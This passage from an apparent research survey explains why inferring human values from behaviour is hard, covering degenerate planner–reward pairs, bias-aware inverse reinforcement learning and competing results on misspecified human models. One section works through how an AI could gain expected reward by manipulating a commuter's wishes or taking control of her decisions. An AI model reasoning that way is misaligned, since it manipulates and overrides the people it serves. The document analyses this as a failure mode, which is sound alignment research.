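A planner that ignores its input seems contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong test whether preferring simplicity works here. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They then construct three pairs that fit any person's behaviour but that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

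| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the commuter | What an AI optimising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She doesn't want anything | Anything at all |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst action | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Every choice she makes is wrong | Get her to do anything except what she does now |

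The argument that simplicity can't exclude these pairs has three steps.

1. Every compatible pair contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra instructions, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Each pair in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. For the indifferent pair, these amount to "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and "the reward is always zero".
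3. The three pairs are therefore nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair, whatever that is.

A similar argument produces a more dangerous pair. Suppose (p, R) describes the commuter correctly, mistakes included. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the pair (−p, −R) also fits everything she does. It describes someone who wants to be late, cold and short of money but is bad at achieving it. This pair is about as simple as the correct one, since it only adds two minus signs. An AI that optimised −R would do the worst it could for her.

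More data can't separate these pairs, because they all predict the same behaviour. Their likelihoods in Bayes' theorem are equal, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. If each extra bit of program length halves the prior probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable and stays that way however long the AI watches.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time would penalise the fully rational pair in the table, because its planner has to consult the whole policy once for every action it considers. But an appendix to the extended version of *Occam's razor is insufficient* sketches a proof that this wouldn't exclude the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the reward that is always zero, and limiting the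 complexity of the planner alone favours the rational and anti-rational planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not others that divide the complexity between the two arbitrarily.

### What the theorems leave open

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct description of the commuter is the single symbol "0" and every other description is very long. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude this by assuming a reasonable language, one in which short programs can express basic operations such as negating a reward function or finding its maximum. Under that assumption, they prove that the three pairs are among the simplest compatible ones and that the negated pair is about as simple as the correct one.

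Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, a full description of human bias has to contain a lot of numbers. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to specify the size of every such effect. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so a description that follows one set of judgements contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Third, people have looked for a simple way to derive values from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

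These arguments are plausible, but the main problem doesn't depend on them. Even if the conjecture were false and the correct pair were among the simplest, the degenerate and negated pairs would be too, so the AI would still have no basis for choosing the correct one.

The AI can learn the commuter's values by asking her only if it assumes that she tends to describe them accurately. Her policy already includes everything she would say if asked, and the negated pair explains her answers as well as it explains her choice of train.

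Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of assumption normative. A normative assumption says which reward functions are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can derive it from observations alone. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows only from statements about what is. It also appears in the likelihood, which an AI with an unknown planner has to calculate as

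P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The AI can't calculate this without P(p), the probability it gives to each planner before it sees any behaviour. Designers who assume Boltzmann rationality have given one planner a probability of 1. People also make assumptions like this about each other. They often agree about whether somebody has made a mistake, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

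A normative assumption can also concern how a person's mind works. The extended version describes a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing with great confidence. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. These two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob, but they would still have to assume that a given pattern in her brain stands for "the chance of winning".

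### Building in known mistakes

Before these theorems, several researchers had added models of specific human errors to IRL. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Evans and colleagues allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one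 does and plans around it.

In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A standard IRL algorithm can only explain these paths as noise or as a liking for donuts or long walks. Their algorithm infers preferences, beliefs and the type of discounting together. It infers from Alice's path that she either behaves very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

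The same approach can infer a preference for something the person chooses less often. Evans and colleagues gave their algorithm the example of a person who went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. The researchers asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said the café.

This supports the algorithm only weakly. The human answers had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so they are consistent with an even split. The test also measures whether the algorithm agrees with human judges, not whether either is right. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the human judges supply the normative assumptions, and the algorithm scores well if its assumptions match theirs.

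### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, and an AI that assumes the wrong ones can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks, then works through the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. An AI that assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

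Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner with a neural network whose structure resembles a standard planning algorithm. Because of the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then tried two further assumptions separately:

- The AI knows what the person wants in some tasks. It learns the person's planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest.
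- The person is close to optimal. The designers first train the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then let it adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both methods on simulated people who moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. Each method's score is the true reward an AI earns by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

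| How the AI models the person | Average over all 12 types of person | Optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 67% | 87% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from optimal | 86% | 89% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no starting point | 3% | 3% |
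| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 72% | 98% |

The 3% score illustrates the impossibility theorem. Without an assumption about rationality, the network found pairs that reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards in those pairs were nearly useless. Starting from optimal planning raised the score to 86%.

A neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs what the AI gains by learning the biases. Their figures only partly support this. The exact calculation beat both learning methods for every type of person without noise, including the biased ones. But its score fell to 9% for two of the noisy types, and its average is lower than that of either method. An AI can also score well on this task while knowing little about most of the squares, because it can find the most rewarding one and stay there.

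In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah explained why Boltzmann rationality deals badly with systematic errors. The model treats each mistake as an unlucky coin flip, so when a person makes the same mistake every time, it is much more likely under the model that they wanted the result than that they were unlucky every time. Suppose the commuter cares only about minutes but takes the slower direct train out of habit. With β = 0.1, an AI that began with even odds would put the odds that she dislikes changing trains at more than 13,000 to 1 after twenty direct journeys in a row. Shah nevertheless said he had come to see Boltzmann rationality as a fairly reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and gives better actions more.

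### What an AI could learn from mistakes it understood

Random mistakes can reveal more about a person's values than perfect choices do, and so can systematic ones if the AI has a correct model of them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this by starting with the equation that an optimal planner solves,

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, P gives the probability of each next state s′ and r is the immediate reward. They then changed one part at a time. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality. Distorting P gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, while changing r can make losses loom larger than gains. A smaller discount factor γ makes the person short-sighted.

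They simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments and gave the AI the correct model of the bias. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias let the AI infer the reward more accurately than it could from a perfectly rational person.

A driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge and has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much speed matters. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever the reward function, so the AI learns almost nothing about which one the driver has. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but leaves the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The AI typically gave the correct reward function a probability of 25% for the far-sighted driver, which is no better than guessing, and 50% for the short-sighted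 one.

The benefit disappears if the AI has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that an AI that treats a biased person as Boltzmann-rational can end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to notice. The AI concludes that the larger reward can't be much better. Limited attention causes the same problem, since a choice only shows that the person preferred it to the options they considered. But the AI often did much better than with the Boltzmann model if it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

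Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function. To run the test on volunteers, they would have had to infer the volunteers' rewards using the same assumptions about bias that they wanted to test. Shah and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. Both studies show what an AI can infer if a true reward exists and the person's errors are of a known kind, but neither can show that real people meet these conditions.

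### Mistakes that wear off

Some mistakes are easier to deal with because people stop making them. Someone new to a city takes bad routes at first, and someone who has never watched a thriller doesn't know whether they like thrillers. Standard IRL assumes a person's policy stays the same, so it treats these early choices as preferences.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that the way a person learns can reveal what they want. In its simplest example, a person can press one of two buttons, and each produces either an apple or a banana. If both buttons produce each fruit half the time, an expert has no reason to prefer either button, so the expert's choices don't reveal which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again has shown that they like apples, but the AI can infer this only if it models the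 person as a beginner. In a larger simulation with 25 possible reward functions, an AI that modelled a learner as an expert gave the correct function a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing, even after 181 demonstrations.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* how much an AI can learn in principle. They first assume only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An AI can then find the best option simply by assuming that whatever the person did last is best. If choices have no lasting effects and the person loses at most f(T) in total over T steps, the AI loses at most 1 + f(T).

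But under this assumption the AI can't learn how good the other options are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any inference method there is a learner for whom the method's total error about the rewards grows in proportion to T, so the average error never falls to zero. To recover the rewards, they need the stronger assumption that the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to estimates that gradually become correct. The AI can then infer the rewards from how often the person picks each option.

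A film recommender may only need to know what somebody will end up liking best. An AI that has to choose among second-best options needs the stronger assumption, for the same reason as an AI that watches a perfect demonstrator. Neither version of the assumption covers mistakes that people never stop making, such as those of the smoker or the naive diner, because both assume that whatever a person eventually settles on is good for them.

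### When the AI can change the person

An AI that acts, rather than only watching, can also change how people behave and then treat the new behaviour as evidence of what they wanted. The extended version of *Occam's razor is insufficient* gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the advertised products.

An AI may do this even if it thinks its interpretation is probably wrong. Suppose the most the commuter can achieve under her true reward is 20 points. The AI could also manipulate her into wanting something that is very easy to provide, and would then score 100 points if her new wishes counted as her values. It gives this a probability of only 1%. Manipulation is then worth

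0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × V,

where V is the true reward she has left afterwards. This is more than 20 as long as V is above about 19.2, so the AI would accept a small but nearly certain loss to her for a small chance of a large gain.

If the commuter isn't fully rational, the AI doesn't need the 1%. It can increase her true reward by replacing her policy with a better one, which means taking control of her decisions. This counts as an improvement in the mathematics of planners and rewards, which has no way to represent that she might want to make her own decisions. A designer could add such a wish to the reward function, but would then have to decide how much weight to give her own way of choosing relative to the results.

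### Is there a true reward to find?

All these methods assume that the person has one true reward function and that the difficulty is finding it. Christiano already doubted this. He thought progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question of what people really want "wasn't well defined" than to answer it.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner argues that AI researchers should give up the idea of true values. People are physical systems, and to infer what a physical system wants, the AI has to choose a way of modelling it. Several models may fit equally well. In Steiner's view, they can all be acceptable descriptions of the same person rather than rival guesses about a hidden fact, and the AI can only compare the values inferred under one model with those inferred under another.

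This changes the meaning of Goodhart's law. On the usual reading, which Steiner calls Absolute Goodhart, optimisation makes the proxy diverge from the true values. On his reading, Relative Goodhart, it makes different sets of inferred values diverge from each other. Three possible explanations of the commuter's journeys illustrate this. In the first, she cares only about minutes and takes the direct train out of habit. In the second, she dislikes changing trains. The third is like the first, but she also likes living near her sister, which her choice of train could never reveal. Each number is how many minutes an option is worth to her, compared with taking the direct train.

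| Option | Only minutes matter | Dislikes changes | Also wants to live near her sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster service with a change | +4 | −6 | +4 |
| Move to a flat beside the office | +50 | +50 | −150 |
| Slow train that takes 90 minutes | −40 | −40 | −40 |

The readings differ by at most 10 minutes on the faster service and by 200 minutes on the flat. A powerful AI that searches for the option with the highest value under one reading will tend to find options like the flat, where the readings differ most.

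If exactly one reading is true, the AI can average over them. If the third reading has a 20% probability, the move is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = +10, so a reasonable gambler would move her. On Steiner's view, the 20% is a weight that somebody chose rather than a probability, and the AI has settled a disagreement between descriptions of the commuter in a way that she might reject. Steiner wants AI to learn people's preferences about how it should model them, which he calls meta-preferences. He admits that this is circular, because the AI has to model people somehow to learn how they want it to model them, but he considers the circularity acceptable.

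Philosophers and economists have another reason to doubt that a single true reward exists. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. But people's preferences are often incomplete, meaning they don't rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose the commuter is choosing between her office job and a teaching job near her home, and neither seems better to her. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for teaching would make her prefer it, but for most people in her position it wouldn't. One common explanation is that the values involved, such as income, time with family and useful work, are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured in a common unit.

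An AI that assumes a reward function will misread such a person. If she leans towards teaching on half the days and towards the office on the other half, an AI using a Boltzmann model will infer that she values the two jobs equally. The £500 then makes teaching look better to the AI, so it will steer her towards teaching. More data wouldn't correct this, because she has no ranking of the two jobs. Economists can represent incomplete preferences with a set of reward functions, where the person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. An AI that averages over the set replaces the missing preference with a fixed exchange rate between her values, and a strong optimiser will exploit that rate.

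Some inferences are still worse than others. The slow train is a bad choice on all three readings in the table, and someone who can't choose between teaching and the office would still prefer higher pay in either job. An AI that put the commuter on the slow train would be wrong under every acceptable description of her. The same is true of the AI that deletes the student's draft and the one that concludes that the commuter wants to be late, cold and poor. Steiner accepts that the familiar examples of Goodhart's law are of this kind. In these cases people are wrong about what optimising the proxy will do, and talking about true values does no harm.

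However, the anti-rational reading would favour the slow train, so this reply works only if somebody has already excluded that reading. People can exclude it because they agree about clear cases of irrationality, and an AI could use that agreement as its normative assumption. People are less likely to agree about circumstances unlike any they have known. Steiner recommends that AI avoid situations in which different models of human preferences diverge. A commenter on his essay objected that sometimes every option leads to unfamiliar circumstances, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies.

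## How accurate must the model of the human be?

Even an AI that avoids unfamiliar situations needs some model of the people it serves, and that model will be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Designers therefore need to know whether a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct reward function. If it does, each improvement in the model brings the AI closer to what people want; otherwise, an AI could predict the commuter's mornings almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about her values.

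Two groups of researchers have studied this question mathematically and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### A tiny error in the wrong place

The more optimistic group, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe the reward function by a parameter θ, which can be one number or several. The AI chooses the θ that makes the observed behaviour most likely under its human model. Hong and colleagues compare the error in θ with the error in the model, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

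D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a) log[π*(a) / π̃(a)],

where π* is the person's real policy, π̃ is the policy the model predicts and the sum runs over all actions a. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right. If the model predicts that the commuter takes the direct train half the time, the divergence is 0.02 if she really takes it on 60% of days and 0.37 if she takes it on 90%.

Their first result, Theorem 2, is negative. Take any environment with continuous actions, any human model and any set of observations. However small a divergence the designer demands, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation and for every reward, but for whom

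‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ max ‖θ − θ′‖².

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and the maximum is the largest squared distance between any two parameters. The ½ should be ¼, because if θ lies between 0 and 1 and the AI infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25. The theorem requires every observed action to be the one the person was most likely to take, so unlucky data doesn't explain the error.

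Hong and colleagues illustrate the proof with a single choice between 0 and 1, which could represent where the commuter stands on a platform. She prefers the front (0) if θ is near 0 and the back (1) if θ is near 1. Suppose she prefers the front and behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except in a strip at the very back, a trillionth of the platform long, where she is a billion times more likely to stand than the model assumes. She stands there on fewer than one morning in a thousand, so the divergence is only about 0.01. The AI sees her only once, when she happens to be in the strip, and wrongly infers that θ is near 1.

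Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice. The proof relies on the person's quirk being exactly where the AI happened to look. The observed position is also a poor sample of her behaviour because, although it is technically the most likely one, she hardly ever stands right next to it.

### When a better model gives better values

Theorem 3 gives a guarantee for more ordinary errors. Under a condition on the two policies,

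E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D(π* ‖ π̃)].

The average on the left is over the data sets the person might produce. The one on the right is over the situations she actually gets into, with her true reward, so the model can be wrong about situations she never meets. The number c comes from the condition, called strong log-concavity, that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

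If the AI has plenty of data, the inferred θ̃ can't fit the person's behaviour better than a perfect description would. The true θ* fits worse than a perfect description by exactly the divergence, so it fits worse than θ̃ by at most that much. Since the fit peaks at θ̃ and curves downwards at a minimum rate, any parameter that fits almost as well as θ̃ must be close to it.

Suppose the commuter counts a change of trains as 10 extra minutes but also has a habit of taking the direct train, which has the same effect as another 5 minutes in its favour. The AI uses the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1 and doesn't know about the habit. With the correct figure of 10 minutes, the model predicts that she takes the direct train on 65% of days, but she takes it on 75%, a divergence of 0.025. The AI concludes that she counts a change as 15 minutes, which is 5 too many. If the true figure could be anything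 from 0 to 20 minutes, c is about 0.001 and the theorem allows a typical error of about 7 minutes. With a habit half as strong, the actual error is 2.5 minutes and the theorem allows just under 4.

In this example, c gets smaller as her behaviour becomes more predictable. If she takes the same train almost every day, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. The same problem arises with a perfect demonstrator.

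Hong and colleagues explain that, under log-concavity, an action that has become less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again as θ rises further. They think many natural ways of behaving satisfy this, but they give a simple counterexample. A person stands in the middle of a 3 × 3 grid, and going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best choice if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. An AI that sees the person go up finds that θ = 1 and θ = 9 fit equally well. Because the likelihood has two peaks instead of one, a slight error in the model of the human can move the best fit from one peak to the other.

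Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases. One is a false belief about how the world works, and the other is myopia, which they represent as a discount factor that is too low. Each bound is proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a person who uses a discount factor of 0.97 where the model assumes 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 500. A model that guessed among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The bounds show that the error vanishes as the bias does, but they are too loose to be useful for a bias of realistic size.

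### Tests on simulated and real people

The experiments are better evidence about realistic biases. In the first set, simulated people moved around 8 × 4 grids towards a goal worth 3 points, and the AI had to infer this value. They could fall into lava, which was worth nothing, or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1 point. On 30% of moves they went in a direction they had not chosen. Some had an illusion of control and underestimated this risk, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much safer. Others were myopic and overvalued the waypoint. The AI assumed they were all noisily optimal.

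The AI's error about the goal's value was small whenever the divergence was small, in all three grids and for both biases. The divergence predicted this error better than the size of the bias did. The same false belief led to a much larger error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more in that grid.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The AI had to infer the horizontal position of the pad from how the player flew. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern.

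Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 human players and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before flying far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more and more of the imitation policy into a model of a near-optimal player, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate, and a small remaining error in the model never produced a very bad inference.

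This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The model improved by moving in a straight line towards the policy that generated the data, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias at a time doesn't have that policy to aim for. In every experiment, the AI also had to infer only one number, because it already knew the rest of the reward function.

The results measure the distance between the inferred and true parameters, rather than what happens when an AI optimises the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because an inferred reward function is meant for environments that haven't been specified yet, and they say that nobody can derive a bound on the AI's performance without knowing the environment.

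### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked exactly how a person may differ from each standard human model before an AI with unlimited data infers the wrong reward. They counted the inferred reward as correct if it has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

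| Human model | The AI finds the right best policies if | The AI ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | the model is exactly right | never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | the person's most likely actions are the best ones | the model is right except perhaps for β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | the model is right except perhaps for α |

As the middle row shows, an AI that assumes people's mistakes follow the exponential formula will still find the best policy when they don't, as long as in every situation the person chooses the best action more often than any other. Someone who usually gets things right but makes odd mistakes meets this condition. The commuter who cares only about minutes fails it by taking the slower train out of habit on most days.

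The table assumes that the AI knows how the person discounts the future and how the environment works. Skalse and Abate proved that, if the AI is wrong about either, none of the three models can guarantee even that the inferred reward function leads to the best policies. They added that a nearly correct assumption would "presumably" give a similar reward function. Their method couldn't test this, because it treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not.

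### What makes two reward functions similar

Testing this required a measure of the distance between reward functions, and the obvious one, numerical difference, is misleading. A commuter who loses 1 point for each minute of travel and one who loses 100 rank all journeys in the same order, although their reward functions are numerically far apart. If one commuter instead loses 0.001 points per minute and the other gains 0.001, their reward functions are numerically almost identical, but they rank journeys in opposite orders.

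Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use the STARC distance, which removes such irrelevant differences before it compares two reward functions. For each function, it considers every version that differs only by potential shaping and redistribution, and picks the one whose numbers are smallest overall (the smallest sum of squares). It then rescales that version to length 1. The distance is half the ordinary distance between the two results:

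d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖,

where s(R) is the standardised version of R. This is the distance, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones, that Skalse and Abate also use in their results on changed environments.

If the commuter faces one choice among three trains, standardising a reward function amounts to subtracting the average and rescaling. Suppose the trains are worth −46, −50 and −90 to someone who counts only minutes. For someone who dislikes changes, the first is worth −56 and the others are the same. The distance between these two reward functions is only 0.11, even though they rank different trains first, because choosing the wrong one of the top two loses little reward compared with taking the 90-minute train.

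With this distance, Skalse and Abate can define what it means for a human model to tolerate an error. Let f be the rule by which the AI assumes that rewards produce policies, and g the rule that the person really follows. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε, so an AI that sees a person with reward R₂ never infers anything further away than ε;
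- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the AI would do equally well if its model were correct;
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the AI never sees behaviour that its model declares impossible;
- f and g are different.

They then characterise exactly which errors the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models tolerate. Apart from differences that don't affect behaviour, the person must act just as the model predicts for somebody whose reward function is within ε of hers. The commuter with the 5-minute habit fits this description, because she acts exactly like someone whose dislike of changes is greater by 5 minutes. The AI's error then equals the distance between her reward function and that other person's.

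### Small errors without a small-error guarantee

Many plausible errors are not of this kind. Skalse and Abate first consider a person whose policy always stays within a small distance δ of what the model predicts. They prove that the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one only if reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. No continuous human model meets this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward causes only a slight change in behaviour, as in both the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

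The commuters who lose or gain 0.001 points per minute show why. With β = 1 per point, the commuter who loses points chooses a train that takes 4 minutes less 50.1% of the time, and the one who gains points chooses it 49.9% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the model is therefore enough for the AI to infer the exact opposite of what a commuter wants.

Skalse and Abate concede that this case alone isn't very worrying, since few people care so little about everything. They also prove that requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size doesn't help, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a reward function without affecting behaviour. A designer could avoid the problem by limiting the size of the reward after standardising it. This assumes that the person is neither nearly indifferent nor nearly perfectly consistent. By Skalse and Abate's criterion, a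 small enough error in a Boltzmann-rational person's observed policy would then cause only a small error in the inferred reward.

Their other two results, on wrong assumptions about the discount factor and about how the environment works, contradict the guess from the year before. However close the AI's assumption is to the truth, no guarantee with ε below 0.5 is possible. A distance of 0.5 is large. Skalse and Abate describe it as the distance between nearly unrelated (orthogonal) reward functions, although their own formula gives 0.71. Both results apply to all three standard models, and the one about the discount factor requires only that the person's actions have some effect on what happens next.

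One of their examples involves slippery ground, and adding some numbers makes it easier to follow. Two people walk on ice. When either tries to step right, she lands straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. The first person gains 1 point for any move to the right and loses 1 for any move to the left. The second enjoys sliding, so she loses 1 point for landing straight to the right and gains 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. For both of them, trying to go right is worth 1 point on average, trying to go left is worth −1, and trying to go up or down is worth 0, so they behave identically.

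An AI that doesn't know about the ice assumes everybody lands where they intended to. It sees both people walk right and infers that both like straight steps to the right. This is the exact opposite of what the second person would want on the dry ground the AI imagines. The problem remains even if only 2% of steps slip, because a person who gains 99 points for each diagonal step to the right still behaves just like the first person.

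The mistake may go unnoticed as long as the AI plans in the same place with the same wrong assumption. It chose a reward function that explains the person's behaviour under that assumption, so planning with both reproduces what she already does. The AI goes wrong when somebody grits the ice or corrects its assumption, or when it tries to do better than she does.

### Why the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate rule out a guarantee for two errors, a wrong discount factor and a false belief about the environment. Hong and colleagues tested the same two errors and found only small effects. Both findings can be correct because small effects in the cases tested don't guarantee small effects in every case.

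The groups measure reward error differently. If an AI infers +0.001 points per minute instead of −0.001, the error is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues concede that their measure may be a poor guide when a small change in the parameters has a large effect on the reward function, and they recommend better measures for future work.

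They also assume that exactly one θ fits the data best, because they see ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. The assumption matters a great deal here, because the AI in the grid experiments considered only rewards that depended on the goal, the waypoint and the lava. It could therefore never mistake a person who wants to reach the goal for one who enjoys slipping on the way there. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones that reward slipping.

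Finally, Skalse and Abate study the worst case. One pair of reward functions that the AI could confuse is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the AI would do well with almost everybody. That pair may include an implausible reward function, such as one that gives a person 99 points for slipping. As with changed environments, the worst case matters less if the true reward function is probably plausible and the algorithm considers only plausible ones. The human model then has to be robust only on the set of plausible reward functions, but Skalse and Abate leave open which set would work for people.

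Hong and colleagues' optimism is therefore reasonable for a task such as landing a spacecraft, where a designer can list everything that matters and only the weights are unknown. Nobody has such a list for human values in general, so the worst case is harder to dismiss there.

Anca Dragan, one of Hong's co-authors, was more guarded in a talk the following year, *Optimized Misalignment* (Dragan, 2023). She called the assumption that people are noisily rational "completely wrong", though sometimes useful, and said log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". She still concluded that better human models will probably lead to better reward functions. But she had made little progress on such models after years of trying, and she hoped that large AI models' understanding of people might help.

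The evidence for "almost" consists of a few simulated biases and one game. Hong and colleagues warn that a designer who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could unknowingly make a catastrophically bad inference.

### Limits on mistakes instead of a model of them

A designer might need to know only how large people's mistakes are, not how they make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for data from several imperfect people. The designer declares an upper limit on how much reward each person loses compared with the best possible policy. The AI then keeps only the reward functions under which every person's loss stays within their limit.

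Suppose the designer declares that the commuter loses at most 5 minutes a day. She takes the direct train every morning. She loses 4 minutes by doing so if only minutes matter, and nothing if she dislikes changing trains, so both reward functions fit the limit. A reward function that makes her want the longest possible journey does not, because she would lose 40 minutes by not taking the 90-minute train. The limit therefore rules out the anti-rational reading of her behaviour, which a preference for simple explanations could not do, but it doesn't settle whether she takes the direct train out of habit or preference.

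Each additional person can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set becomes accurate if some mixture of the people's policies comes close to the best one and their limits are tight. They also prove that nobody has to be close to the best policy if the group together covers enough of the task and the limits exclude the wrong reward functions.

They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one shortcut. They judged each inferred reward by how far the truly best policy's score under it fell below the highest possible score. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, including their shared mistakes.

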